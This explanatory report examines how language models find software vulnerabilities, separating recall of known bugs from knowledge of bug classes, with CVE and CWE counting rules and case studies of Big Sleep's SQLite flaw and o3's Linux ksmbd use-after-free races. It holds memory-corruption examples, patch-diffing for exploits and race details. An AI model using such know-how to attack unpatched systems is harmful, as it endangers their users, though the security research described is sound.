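# Recall of known bugs and knowledge of bug classes in AI vulnerability discovery

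## Known bugs, bug classes and what a model can remember

In AI vulnerability discovery, a language model reads source code or a compiled program and reports security flaws that an attacker could exploit. These models have learned from a large public record of earlier flaws, including write-ups, the faulty code and the fixes. Human reviewers learn from the same record, but a model may also remember the details of particular bugs. A correct answer can then suggest more skill than the model needed to produce it.

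Suppose a model reads an image viewer's code and correctly reports that one function copies a title from the image file into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the title fits. The maintainers (the people who look after the code) fix the flaw. Somebody then points out that a different image program had the same mistake six years ago, in a function that does the same job, and that the old flaw is public. What does the report show about the model's ability to find bugs?

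The model may have found the flaw by analyzing the code in front of it. It may have used what any trained reviewer knows, that copying without a length check is worth looking for. It may have recalled the old bug and searched for a similar one. Or the viewer's programmers may have taken the function from the older program, so that the "new" flaw is the old one in another place. The model's report could be the same in all four cases.

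### Flaws, fixes and public records

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to do harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product, with a bad effect on confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data changes) or availability (the service stops).

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each record has a number, which normally refers to one specific vulnerability. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. People use "a CVE" loosely for the number, the record or the flaw itself, and the CVE Program's *Terminology* lists "CVE" on its own as ambiguous. The programme authorises software makers, open-source projects, research groups and other organisations to assign the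 numbers.

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system, which stores each change as a commit with the lines removed and added, the author, the date and a short message. A patch is a change that repairs a flaw. In an open-source project, it is usually a commit that anyone can read. Attackers compare the code before and after the patch and work back to the flaw, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They study N-days, which are flaws that have been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. A zero-day is a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about.

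It can be hard to tell whether a flaw became public before a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the fix was publicly readable in the repository for a median of 19 days before users got the release that carried it. The year in a CVE number is at best a rough guide, because under the CVE Program's rules it can be the year the flaw was first disclosed, the year the record was published, or the year someone reserved the number. A flaw with a CVE number from after the cutoff may therefore have had a public fix before the cutoff.

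### Two common mistakes in C

Two kinds of mistake recur in the cases below. Both are typical of C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand.

The first is the stack buffer overflow. A buffer is a block of memory set aside for data, and the stack is the area where a running function keeps its temporary variables.

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[16];         /* room for 16 bytes */
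    strcpy(buf, name);    /* copies all of name, however long */
}
```

If the name is too long, the copy runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites the memory next to it. The stack also holds the return address, where the program should resume when the function ends. MITRE's *CWE-121* describes that address as the most prominent security-critical data on the stack, since an attacker who can change it can redirect the program.

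Use-after-free involves memory that a program allocates temporarily. In C, `malloc` allocates a block, `free` releases it, and a pointer holds the block's address.

```c
char *msg = malloc(100);   /* borrow a block */
if (error) free(msg);      /* on error, give it back */
write_log(msg);            /* then use it anyway */
```

After an error, the last line uses memory that the program has already freed. The system may have reallocated the block by then, in which case the old pointer points to other data in the program. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, this kind of bug can crash the program, leak sensitive information or let an attacker run their own code.

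Knowing about the bug class helps a reviewer more with stack overflows than with use-after-free, where most of the work of finding a bug remains. MITRE labels the stack overflow "primary" because it can exist without any other mistake, and sometimes a single line is enough to reveal one. It labels use-after-free "resultant" because it follows from another error, such as a race between threads or confusion over which part of the program should free the block. The freeing and the later use may be in different files, and the flaw may appear only when events happen in a certain order.

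### When two flaws count as one

A bug instance is one flaw at one place in one codebase. A bug class is a kind of mistake that many instances share, such as use-after-free. The distinction is clear in easy examples, but applying it to real software requires deciding where one instance stops and the next begins. The CVE Program has to make that decision every day, so its counting rules are a useful reference.

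The central test is whether two flaws are "independently fixable". Under the CVE Program's current rules, flaws that pass it should get different numbers, and if the assigning organisation is unsure, the flaws should share one. An older page, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains the test as whether someone could write a fix for only the bug in question, even if the vendor doesn't fix the bugs separately. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed this test as a replacement for counting by vulnerability type.

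Suppose the image viewer has two functions that lack a necessary check, one that copies the title and one that copies the photographer's name. Fixing the first leaves the second open, so there are two vulnerabilities. But if both functions call the same helper and the missing check belongs in the helper, one fix closes both, and there is one vulnerability, however many ways there are to crash the program. The CVE Program likewise counts mistakes that depend on each other as one vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow that happens only when a number has first grown too large for its storage and wrapped round to a small value.

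Different products get the same number only if they share the vulnerable code. Five products that include the same faulty library get one number, while two products whose programmers made the same mistake separately get two. The default in cases of doubt is reversed here, so an organisation that cannot tell whether the products share the vulnerable code should assign different numbers. The older MITRE page called for a separate number for each affected codebase, even where the code was the same. The programme does not apply new rules to old entries, so counts from different years are not strictly comparable.

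The rules leave some cases to judgment. Projects copy code from one another and edit it for years, and the rules give no formula for deciding when a copy stops being shared code. If a patch fixes only part of a flaw, the CVE Program allows the remainder to count as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. It also says that assigning organisations must judge for themselves how to interpret "independently fixable".

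The idea of one number per bug also has exceptions. In August 2026 the network-equipment maker Cisco published an advisory that puts multiple flaws Cisco had found internally under the single number CVE-2026-20269, grouped by a very broad kind of mistake. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces the advisory.

So a new CVE number is fairly good evidence that a product needed a separate repair, but poor evidence that the finder needed a new idea. The photographer's-name bug would get its own number even if the finder had only read about the title bug and checked the next function.

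Security researchers use the term "variant analysis" for the search for bugs that repeat a known mistake, in the same codebase or another. Each such bug is a variant, and the known flaw or fix that the search starts from is the seed. The practice is older than language models.

### From general to specific kinds of mistake

CVE lists individual vulnerabilities, while its companion, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists kinds of mistake. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains CWE, and the October 2026 edition contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances.

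The list has four levels of detail. A pillar is the most general kind of weakness. A class is very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology. A base has enough detail to suggest ways of detecting or preventing the mistake, and a variant is specific to a certain type of product, often one language or technology. MITRE relates the lower three levels to how many aspects of a mistake an entry specifies, such as the behaviour, the resource or the language.

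One chain runs from MITRE's *CWE-664*, a pillar, down to the memory leak, in which a program borrows memory and never gives it back.

| Level | Aspects pinned down | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | a general theme | CWE-664: improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | one or two | CWE-404: improper resource shutdown or release |
| Base | two or three | CWE-772: missing release of a resource after its effective lifetime |
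| Variant | three to five | CWE-401: missing release of memory after its effective lifetime |

MITRE arranges these entries from general to specific. The top entry covers mishandling a resource that the program uses. The next covers mishandling it at the end of that use, the one below that covers failing to release it, and the bottom entry covers failing to release memory in particular.

Both toy bugs above are also CWE variants. The stack overflow comes under MITRE's *CWE-787*, a base that covers any write past the end or before the beginning of a buffer. That base comes under *CWE-119*, a class for memory operations that go outside a buffer's bounds. MITRE discourages using that class, or the pillar in the table, to label real vulnerabilities.

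In ordinary security talk, use-after-free is a "bug class", but CWE calls it a variant and uses "class" for a more general level. A CWE variant is a description that thousands of flaws may fit, while a variant in variant analysis is an actual flaw in a program. From here on, "variant" always means a particular flaw that repeats a known one, and "bug class" has its everyday sense.

More importantly, a bug description can be much more specific than the lowest CWE level. "Writes past the end of a buffer on the stack" fits a great many bugs in a great many programs, while "copies the title field of this image format into a buffer sized for an older version of the format" fits perhaps three. CWE has no entry for the second description, yet a searcher who has it has nearly found the bug. Class knowledge, meaning learned knowledge of how a kind of mistake arises and looks, can be as general as the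 first description, as specific as the second, or anywhere in between. The more specific it gets, the more it resembles instance recall, which is producing the answer about a particular bug from a remembered record of that bug. One formal way to separate them is to ask whether the model would still have answered correctly if that record had been missing from its training data.

### Four routes from a known flaw to a model

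A model can learn of a known flaw from its training, the prompt, the project's files and history, or the web. Training stores what the model learns as numbers called weights. The other three sources supply context, which is the information a model receives or looks up during the task.

The weights are the hardest route to check, because an experimenter cannot remove a model's memory of one bug, and a model that answers from memory may leave no sign of it. The usual precaution is to test on flaws from after the training cutoff. Xiao and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, did this with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. All 21 dated from January and February 2026, after the cutoff of every model tested. The models are therefore very unlikely to have recalled those flaws, but they still had everything they had learned about older Windows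 flaws, including any that the new ones resemble.

The experimenter at least knows what the prompt contained. In the Windows test, the models received the program before and after the patch, a function-by-function comparison of the two versions, and Microsoft's public advisory, which names the bug class. A prompt can also reveal more than the experimenter intends. For example, a researcher who cuts a large codebase down to the one file with the flaw in it has shown the model roughly where to look, even if the prompt doesn't describe the flaw.

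A project's own files are an easily overlooked source of information about known bugs. The commit history may describe every past security fix, and comments and change logs may mention a weak spot. Regression tests, which maintainers add to check that a fixed bug stays fixed, often contain the input that triggered it. In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave the models each of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine without its regression test, the advisory text or the original reporter's example.

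A model with web access can find all of this at once, and if the flaw has been published, it may also find the answer. Cutting the network connection prevents this, and Xiao and colleagues did so in both experiments.

If a model found a known bug in its context, by opening an old commit or running a search, the session log normally shows it. Recall from the weights leaves no such record, so most arguments about what models remember have to rely on dates and indirect tests. A seed in the prompt may also lead the model to recall a related bug from its weights, in which case the log will show only the seed.

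### Finding flaws and measuring skill

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the result is for.

Memory of known bugs is useful if the aim is to find flaws so that people can fix them. For example, a model may recognise that a program contains an unpatched copy of a function whose original was fixed years ago. The copy puts the program's users at risk, and the maintainers have no reason to care how the model found it. However, a model that matches code to a remembered flaw may also report the flaw in a copy that already has the fix, and someone then has to take time to check the report.

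When a test is meant to measure a model's skill, it matters whether the model worked out each answer or remembered it from training, because people use the score to predict how the model will do on code with no public record. Suppose a model finds 12 of the 20 published flaws in a test. Its detection rate, the share of real flaws found, is 60%. But if it remembers 10 of the flaws from training, and finds 9 of those and only 3 of the other 10, then 30% is the better estimate for unfamiliar code. Even this estimate assumes that the remembered flaws are otherwise as hard to find as the rest, which is doubtful because the best-known bugs are not a random sample. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination. Knowledge of bug classes does not distort a score in the same way, because the model can also use it on unfamiliar code.

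Finding flaws and measuring a model's ability are not always separate purposes. A bank that wants a model to check its private software cares only about finding flaws, but before it relies on a clean report, it needs to know how well the model does without a public record. A published discovery often serves both purposes, because maintainers get a fix and readers get an impression of what the model can do.

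Four questions help to sort out what a particular result is evidence of.

1. Which flaw was already known? It may be the very bug that the model reported, a close relative, or only the general kind of mistake.
2. Who knew it? A flaw that only the maintainers or the experimenter knew of is unlikely to be in the training data, though it can still shape the prompt.
3. How did it reach the model, by which of the four routes?
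4. What was left to work out? Even with a seed in hand, a model may have to find the second location, follow the program's logic to it, and establish that an attacker can get there.

In the Firefox experiment, the known flaws were the target bugs themselves. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, knew about them, and anyone who read its public repository could too. The models received the patches in the prompt and had to understand each one and write an input that crashed the old version of the engine but not the repaired one. The strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, did this for 14 of the 18 patches, and in the Windows experiment it reached a crash for 18 of 21. Xiao and colleagues wanted to measure how fast a model can turn a patch into a working attack, so giving it the patch was the right design. But the figures would be badly misleading as an estimate of the rate at which the model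 finds flaws in code that nobody has marked.

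## How Big Sleep used a past fix to find a new SQLite bug

Xiao and colleagues gave their models a patch and asked for an attack on the flaw it repaired. In 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep instead started from a past fix and used variant analysis to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, in this case a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was developed by two Google teams, Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, and the AI laboratory DeepMind.

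Google Project Zero believed Big Sleep's discovery of the SQLite bug was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The model's prompt included the earlier fix, and the model had also learned a good deal about SQLite in training.

### Why researchers look for variants

One bug is a reason to suspect others, because a programmer who misunderstood a rule in one function may have made the same mistake in another. A hurried fix may also block only the code path described in the bug report.

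Attackers also exploit variants of flaws that are already public. Since 2014, Project Zero has tracked zero-days used in attacks. For 2020, Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, counted 24 and judged 6 of them closely related to publicly known flaws. Two Windows printing flaws, for example, differed in little more than the type of message the attacker sent to the faulty code. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants among 18 zero-days. For the whole year, Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 among 41.

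*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) found only two of 58 zero-days novel. The other 56 followed familiar patterns, as a new use-after-free in a browser usually does. This is a looser standard than the one used for the 2020 and 2022 counts, which include only flaws that resemble a particular earlier flaw.

These figures cover only detected and disclosed attacks, and they change as more are found. The 2023 review, for example, puts the 2021 total at 69. Stone also uses "variant" more broadly than this report does. One of the 2022 cases was a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers had fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. In others, the patch had blocked one route to the flaw but left the flaw itself in place. Because these are old bugs whose repairs failed, the counts are strong evidence that it is useful to check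 what a fix missed, but weaker evidence that programmers repeat the same mistake in unrelated code.

Stone recommends that defenders look for the same pattern elsewhere, audit the affected component more thoroughly, and work out why automated testing missed the bug, so that attackers who lose one flaw have to start again from nothing. Attackers and researchers sometimes find the same variant. In December 2020, Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi found a flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems, starting from one that attackers had used earlier that year. Attackers also had the new flaw, which is among the zero-days Stone lists for 2021.

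### An automated search in 2011

Researchers automated part of this work long before language models could read code. *Vulnerability Extrapolation* (Yamaguchi, Lindner and Rieck, 2011) describes a program that takes one known flaw and ranks every function in a codebase by its similarity to the function containing that flaw.

The program first lists the names of the functions and data types that each function uses. It turns each list into a vector with one number for every name in the codebase. The number is zero if the function does not use that name, and otherwise a weight that is lower for names that appear everywhere. The program then uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to combine names that tend to occur together into 200 patterns. Finally, it compares two functions *x* and *y* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, x·y / (|x| |y|), which is 1 if they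 use the same patterns in the same proportions and 0 if they have no patterns in common.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on FFmpeg, a library for decoding video. The seed was a flaw from 2010 in the code for one video format. They read the 20 highest-ranked of 6,778 functions. The closest match, with a similarity of 0.96, had a similar flaw that the developers had already fixed. A function in a different file, for a different video format, scored 0.72 and contained a zero-day. Like the seed, it calculated a position in the image buffer from numbers in the video file without checking that the position was inside the buffer.

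Four functions scored between those two, and the researchers reported no flaw in any of them. The ranking showed where to look, but a person still had to recognise the mistake. The method found a variant that simply comparing the text would have missed, because the two functions look quite different. *Generalized Vulnerability Extrapolation using Abstract Syntax Trees* (Yamaguchi, Lottmann and Rieck, 2012) later extended the method to compare code structure as well.

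In this experiment, the program contained information about one flaw, the seed, and the human reader supplied the knowledge of the bug class. A language model can supply both kinds of knowledge, which makes them harder to separate.

### The experiment on SQLite

Google Project Zero chose variant analysis because a known bug gives the model a concrete theory to start from, that a similar bug probably exists somewhere. The team thought this suited the models of 2024 better than an open-ended search. Earlier that year, a team in an AI security competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had found a bug in SQLite, and Project Zero wanted to see whether there was a more serious one.

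The researchers collected recent commits to SQLite and manually removed those that were trivial or changed only documentation. They put each remaining commit's message and diff (the lines removed and added) into the prompt and asked the agent to review the current code for related problems that might still be unfixed. People therefore chose the commits the agent started from, although an agent with access to a project's history can also find its own.

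The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a change to SQLite's query planner that SQLite (2024) dates to 4 June 2024. A database query can contain conditions, such as "only rows where the price is above 10", which SQLite calls constraints. Before running a query on a virtual table, whose rows come from program code instead of stored data, the planner passes the constraints to that code to find out which ones the code can use. The June change corrected how the planner handled constraints that appear in several alternatives of an "or" condition.

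SQLite's developers described the change Big Sleep started from as a query-planning fix. They did not label it a security problem, and it was not tied to a published vulnerability.

### The flaw, with numbers

The agent found the bug in `generate_series`, a virtual table that produces a sequence of numbers. A query can set the sequence's start, stop and step size. SQLite uses a number to identify the column that a constraint applies to: 0 for the value itself, 1 for start, 2 for stop and 3 for step. A constraint on the row ID, which is not an ordinary column, gets the special number -1.

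The code deals with the value column separately. For the others it subtracts 1 and uses the result as a position in an array of seven elements. Simplified, it looks like this:

```c
int aIdx[7];                    /* positions 0 to 6 */
iCol = iColumn - 1;             /* start 0, stop 1, step 2 */
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );   /* checked in debug builds only */
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

For a row-ID constraint, the index is -1 minus 1, or -2, so the last line writes to `aIdx[-2]`. C does not check array bounds, so the program writes to memory two elements before the start of the array. Project Zero calls the bug a stack buffer underflow because the write lands before the start of the buffer, rather than past its end as in the earlier `greet` example. In the team's test build, that memory held part of a pointer that the code was about to use, so the researchers considered the flaw probably exploitable.

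An older version of the function was safe because it skipped every column number below 1, including 0 and -1. On 22 August 2024, a developer extended the function to use constraints on the value column, a change that SQLite (2024) lists as an enhancement. The new code needed to let 0 through, so the developer replaced the old test with one for 0 alone, which no longer excluded -1. The repair on 9 October, which SQLite (2024) describes as fixing a problem introduced by the August change, put the old test back around the new one. The flaw had existed for 48 days and had not appeared in an official release.

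Programmers call a special number like this -1 a sentinel, and forgetting about one is a familiar mistake. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, exploited by attackers in 2025, in which the code failed to check for a sentinel of -2. A reviewer who knows this bug class will check every place that uses such a field to see what happens when it holds the sentinel.

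### How the agent reached the bug

The agent began by reading the June diff. It suggested that any vulnerability would most likely be in two planner functions that the diff had changed, where the code might handle constraints incorrectly. That was a reasonable place to look, but the suggestion did not describe a specific bug.

After reading more code, the agent adapted a test that came with the June change and ran it. The test failed because it needed an optional module that this build of SQLite did not have. The agent then searched the source code for another virtual table, listed several built-in ones, and picked `generate_series` as a starting point. It was still trying to trigger "incorrect constraint handling" in the planner, but had not specified what the error would be.

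The program then crashed in the code for `generate_series`, not in the planner functions the agent had suspected. The agent correctly explained the cause only after the crash. It identified the column field, noted that a row-ID constraint sets it to -1, worked out that the result would be -2, and wrote a one-line query to trigger that case. The team considered the agent's final summary almost ready to send to the developers.

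It also helped that Project Zero had given the agent a debug build. The `assert` line stops the program when its condition is false, but a release build leaves that line out. In the debug build, the bad write showed up as a crash with a line number and the failed condition. In a release build, the same query could have corrupted memory without such a clear message.

Google Project Zero calls the bug "only loosely related" to the seed. The faulty code was written eleven weeks after the June fix, so the fix could not have overlooked it. The seed bug concerned how the planner matched up shared conditions, while the new one was a missing check for a special value. Both involve SQLite's handling of constraints on virtual tables. By this report's definitions, the agent was doing variant analysis but did not find a variant. The team notes that this is common when people do variant analysis, since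 understanding one bug in a codebase often leads a researcher to other problems.

The seed therefore gave the agent a rough location to search and a test to adapt, but not the mistake itself. It is hard to say how much this helped, because Project Zero did not report how often the agent found the bug in the same code with no seed or with an unrelated commit. The team also did not say how many commits it tried or how many runs failed, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

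### What came from training

Gemini 1.5 Pro cannot have recalled this bug from its training data. Google Cloud's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* gives the model's training cutoff as May 2024, before both the seed and the faulty code. Project Zero does not specify which version it used, but the newer of the two versions Google Cloud lists came out on 24 September, two weeks before the public fix. So even if later data had got into the training set, it could have included the faulty code but not a public record of the flaw.

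The researchers remarked that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did. In some runs, it used `generate_series` when it needed a test, without first checking which virtual tables were available. In the successful run it did search, so its choice there may have drawn on both memory and the source code.

Most of what the agent needed was available from more than one place:

| What the agent used | Where it could have come from |
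|---|---|
| Constraints on virtual tables are worth examining | The seed in the prompt |
| `generate_series` is a convenient table for a test | Training, or the search of the source code |
| A row-ID constraint has column number -1 | Training, or a comment beside the field in the source code |
| The result must be between 0 and 2 | The `assert` line in the source code |
| A query can break that rule | The crash |

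The third row is the key fact about the bug, but it is unclear where the agent got it. An explicit comment beside the field defines -1 as the row ID. The June change also modifies SQLite's text-search extension, where nearby code treats a negative column number as the row ID. A model with no memory of SQLite could have learned the convention from either. The agent's explanation swaps the numbers of the stop and step columns, which are correct in the source code. This mistake didn't affect the result, but it is a small hint that the agent was relying on memory at this stage.

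The training data probably also included older versions of this function, which still had the safe test. A model that remembered them could in principle notice that the test was missing. The transcript excerpts that Project Zero published show no sign of this, since the agent pointed to the right field only after the crash.

Knowing SQLite in this way is ordinary expertise, since a database specialist would also use `generate_series` without looking it up. But the model's familiarity with SQLite limits what the result shows about other software. SQLite is one of the most widely discussed programs, and the same model might have been much slower on a private codebase with its own conventions.

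### The comparison with fuzzing

The usual automated way to find such bugs is fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. SQLite's developers and Google had fuzzed it for years, so the researchers wondered why nobody had already found the bug.

Existing fuzzers missed the bug partly because they were not testing this code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, ran a version of SQLite without `generate_series`. A second fuzzing setup included an older copy of the function, from before the mistake was introduced. The flaw was also less than seven weeks old when the team reported it, so it would be misleading to say that years of fuzzing had missed it.

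The team then ran its own test with AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same SQLite command-line program that the agent had received, after checking that the starting examples contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours, or roughly six days on a single processor core. The team tried to make the task easier, for instance by adding those words to the fuzzer's dictionary. It concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

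AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program and builds on them. This helps little here, because a harmless query and the dangerous one can run through the same lines and differ only in the column number. Someone reading the code who understands what that number means has an advantage. Still, AFL is a weak baseline for this task. It alters text without using SQL's grammar, and SQLite rejects most of the results before they reach the faulty code. In 2024, Project Zero thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

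### A flaw that attackers already knew

Big Sleep's next well-known SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965, started from Google's threat intelligence instead of a past fix. Writing for Google in *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) says this intelligence helped the agent find the flaw, which had been "known only to threat actors". A Google spokesperson gave more detail in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the few indicators they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it.

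In 2024 Big Sleep started from a public fix for a different bug, whereas in 2025 some people already knew about the target flaw itself but were keeping it secret. That secrecy makes recall from training unlikely, but the indicators may have narrowed the search a great deal, and Google declined to say what they were. People also had a larger role than the headlines suggested. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

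## How o3 found a bug in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server

Big Sleep started from a fix that its researchers had put in the prompt. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, part of the Linux kernel's source code and told it to look for use-after-free bugs, without showing it an earlier fix. One of o3's reports described a flaw that was new to Heelan. It closely resembled a flaw he had found by hand in the same code and had not mentioned in the prompt.

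The code belongs to ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. It implements SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files over a network. Because ksmbd is part of the kernel, an attacker who exploits a memory flaw in it may gain control of the whole machine. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he began auditing ksmbd as a break from building tools around language models. When o3 came out, he gave it a quick test on the bugs he had already found.

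### The bug Heelan already knew

The test bug was CVE-2025-37778. When someone logs in, ksmbd creates a session with a pointer, `sess->user`, to an object in memory that holds the user's details. A client can send a second "session setup" request for a session that is already logged in. If the request uses Kerberos, a login system common on company networks, ksmbd frees the old user object and calls a function that should replace it. That function can return without replacing it, according to *CVE-2025-37778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The session setup code then uses the freed memory.

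To find this flaw, a reader has to notice that a client can reach the line that frees the object, that some paths through the login function leave the old pointer in place, and that other code uses the pointer afterwards. Heelan considered it neither trivial nor very complicated. He could walk a colleague through it in ten minutes, and the ksmbd functions on the way to the flaw total about 3,300 lines.

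Heelan already knew about the flaw, but o3 had no public record of it to recall. OpenAI's developer documentation page *o3* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 June 2024, and Heelan's repairs date from 2025. He also gave o3 no tools, so it could not search the web or open the project's history. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he instructed o3 to look for dangling pointers (pointers to memory that the program has already freed) that lead to use-after-free vulnerabilities, but he did not name a particular bug.

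Heelan's knowledge of the bug still shaped the test. He chose the session setup code because he knew it contained a bug, and he told o3 to look for the right bug class. He also knew how much code to include. He gave o3 the session setup handler and the functions it calls, down to a call depth of three, which was the depth needed to include everything relevant to the flaw. He added the code that receives requests and closes connections.

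Heelan wanted a selection rule that an automated tool could follow, so he expanded a whole handler instead of picking functions by hand. But he set the rule with the known bug in mind. A tool without that knowledge would have had to try other handlers, depths and bug classes, and someone would have had to check the resulting false reports.

### Eight finds in a hundred runs

Heelan sent o3 the same prompt 100 times. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so repeating the prompt gives a rough detection rate for this one bug. o3 found it in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counts "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives.

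Those figures add up to 102. The first two count runs and the third counts reports, so a couple of runs may have contained two false reports each. Heelan does not explain the difference. Either way, false reports outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one.

He gave the same test to two models from Anthropic, and later gave o3 a larger amount of code.

| Model | Code in the prompt | Runs that found the Kerberos flaw |
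|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, which matches their 8 and 3 finds, but these numbers are small. If the two models were equally good at finding the bug, 11 finds would still split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The test also covers only one bug, so it can't show which model is better at finding use-after-free flaws in general.

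The prompt may also have affected the results. Heelan told o3 that reporting nothing was better than reporting a false or hypothetical flaw. This instruction could have discouraged correct reports as well as wrong ones, and he had not run enough tests to know whether the prompt helped. He also deleted the file of code after the original runs and regenerated it for publication. He believes the new file is effectively the same, but he did not repeat the experiment with it.

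### A second flaw in the logoff code

In the larger test, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command and the code that sets up connections, closes them and passes requests to the handlers, about 12,000 lines in total. He wanted to know whether a tool could simply give o3 whole files. In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once.

While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a different flaw, in the code that logs a user off. This flaw became CVE-2025-37899. He does not say how many runs reported it, but he puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

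Heelan's knowledge of the Kerberos flaw influenced this result less. He no longer pointed o3 at the session setup handler, and he did not know that the logoff handler contained a bug. But he had still chosen the module and the bug class.

In both flaws ksmbd frees the same object. Simplified, the two pieces of code look like this:

```c
/* session setup with Kerberos */
if (session_is_valid)
    free_user(sess->user);      /* old address stays in sess->user */
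result = log_in_again(sess);    /* may not put in a new user */

/* logoff */
free_user(sess->user);          /* another request may be using it */
sess->user = NULL;
```

The Kerberos code can go wrong even when ksmbd is handling one request at a time, because a failed login leaves the old pointer in place. The logoff code clears the pointer by setting it to NULL, which means "points to nothing", so it goes wrong only when ksmbd is handling two requests at once.

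SMB allows this because a client can attach a second network connection to an existing session, which the protocol calls binding. The server may then handle requests from the two connections in separate threads, which are sequences of instructions that run alongside each other and share memory. If one thread logs the session off while the other is still saving a file for it, the second thread may use the user object after the first has freed it. This is a race, meaning the result depends on which thread reaches the object first.

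o3 explained the cause correctly. It noted that a request on the second connection registers its use of the session but not of the user object inside it. It also pointed out that the logoff handler waits for other requests on its own connection to finish, but not for requests on other connections. Heelan believed this was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

The two flaws are separate bug instances because they are in different handlers and fixing one does not fix the other. By the definitions used here, the logoff flaw is a variant of the Kerberos flaw, since both handlers free the user object without making sure nothing will use it again. But o3 did not do variant analysis the way Big Sleep did, because the code it received contained both unrepaired flaws and its instructions did not identify either as a starting point.

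### Why clearing the pointer was not enough

Heelan's first patch for the Kerberos flaw added one line to set `sess->user` to NULL after the object was freed. This is a standard repair for a dangling pointer. It works if only one thread uses the pointer, but a second thread could use it in the short gap between freeing the object and clearing the pointer.

| Order | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|
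| 1 | | Starts a request for the same session |
| 2 | Frees the user object | |
| 3 | | Reads `sess->user`, still gets the old address and uses freed memory |
| 4 | Sets `sess->user` to NULL | |

If thread 2 reads the pointer after the fourth step instead, it gets NULL, and using it can crash the server. Clearing the pointer before freeing the object would not solve the problem, because thread 2 might already have copied the address. The program has to make thread 1 wait, keep count of the threads using the object, or avoid freeing it at that point.

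Heelan realised that his patch was insufficient when he read o3's report on the logoff handler, which already set the pointer to NULL and was still vulnerable. He had used session binding to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw, but had not thought of it when he wrote the patch for this one.

He then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some contained the same mistake he had made, while others noted that binding would defeat the simple repair. Heelan concluded that he would "in theory" have produced a better fix with o3 than without it, but he doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice the better answer among so many false ones.

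These better answers are useful evidence about o3's ability, because no fix for the Kerberos flaw had been published for it to recall. They also show that knowing a relevant fact does not guarantee using it. Heelan knew about session binding but overlooked it, and o3 considered it in only some runs.

The second patch removes the early free from the Kerberos code. In the version reproduced in Heelan, in *[PATCH OLK-5.10] ksmbd*, the server compares the newly authenticated user with the one already in the session. If they match, it keeps the existing object and frees the new copy; otherwise, it refuses the request. For the logoff flaw, Heelan (2025), in *ksmbd*, deleted the four lines that freed the object and cleared the pointer. This does not leak memory, because ksmbd separately frees the user object when it destroys the session.

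The incomplete first repair also makes the bugs harder to count. NVD's *CVE-2025-37924 Detail* treats the remaining race in the Kerberos code as a separate vulnerability, but the Linux distribution openEuler filed the same second patch under the original number, CVE-2025-37778, with a note that the first commit "still has issues". Heelan's work on two pieces of code therefore produced three CVE numbers.

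### Earlier races in the logoff code

Although the logoff flaw was new, ksmbd's developers had repaired similar races in the same handler before, and they had done so in public.

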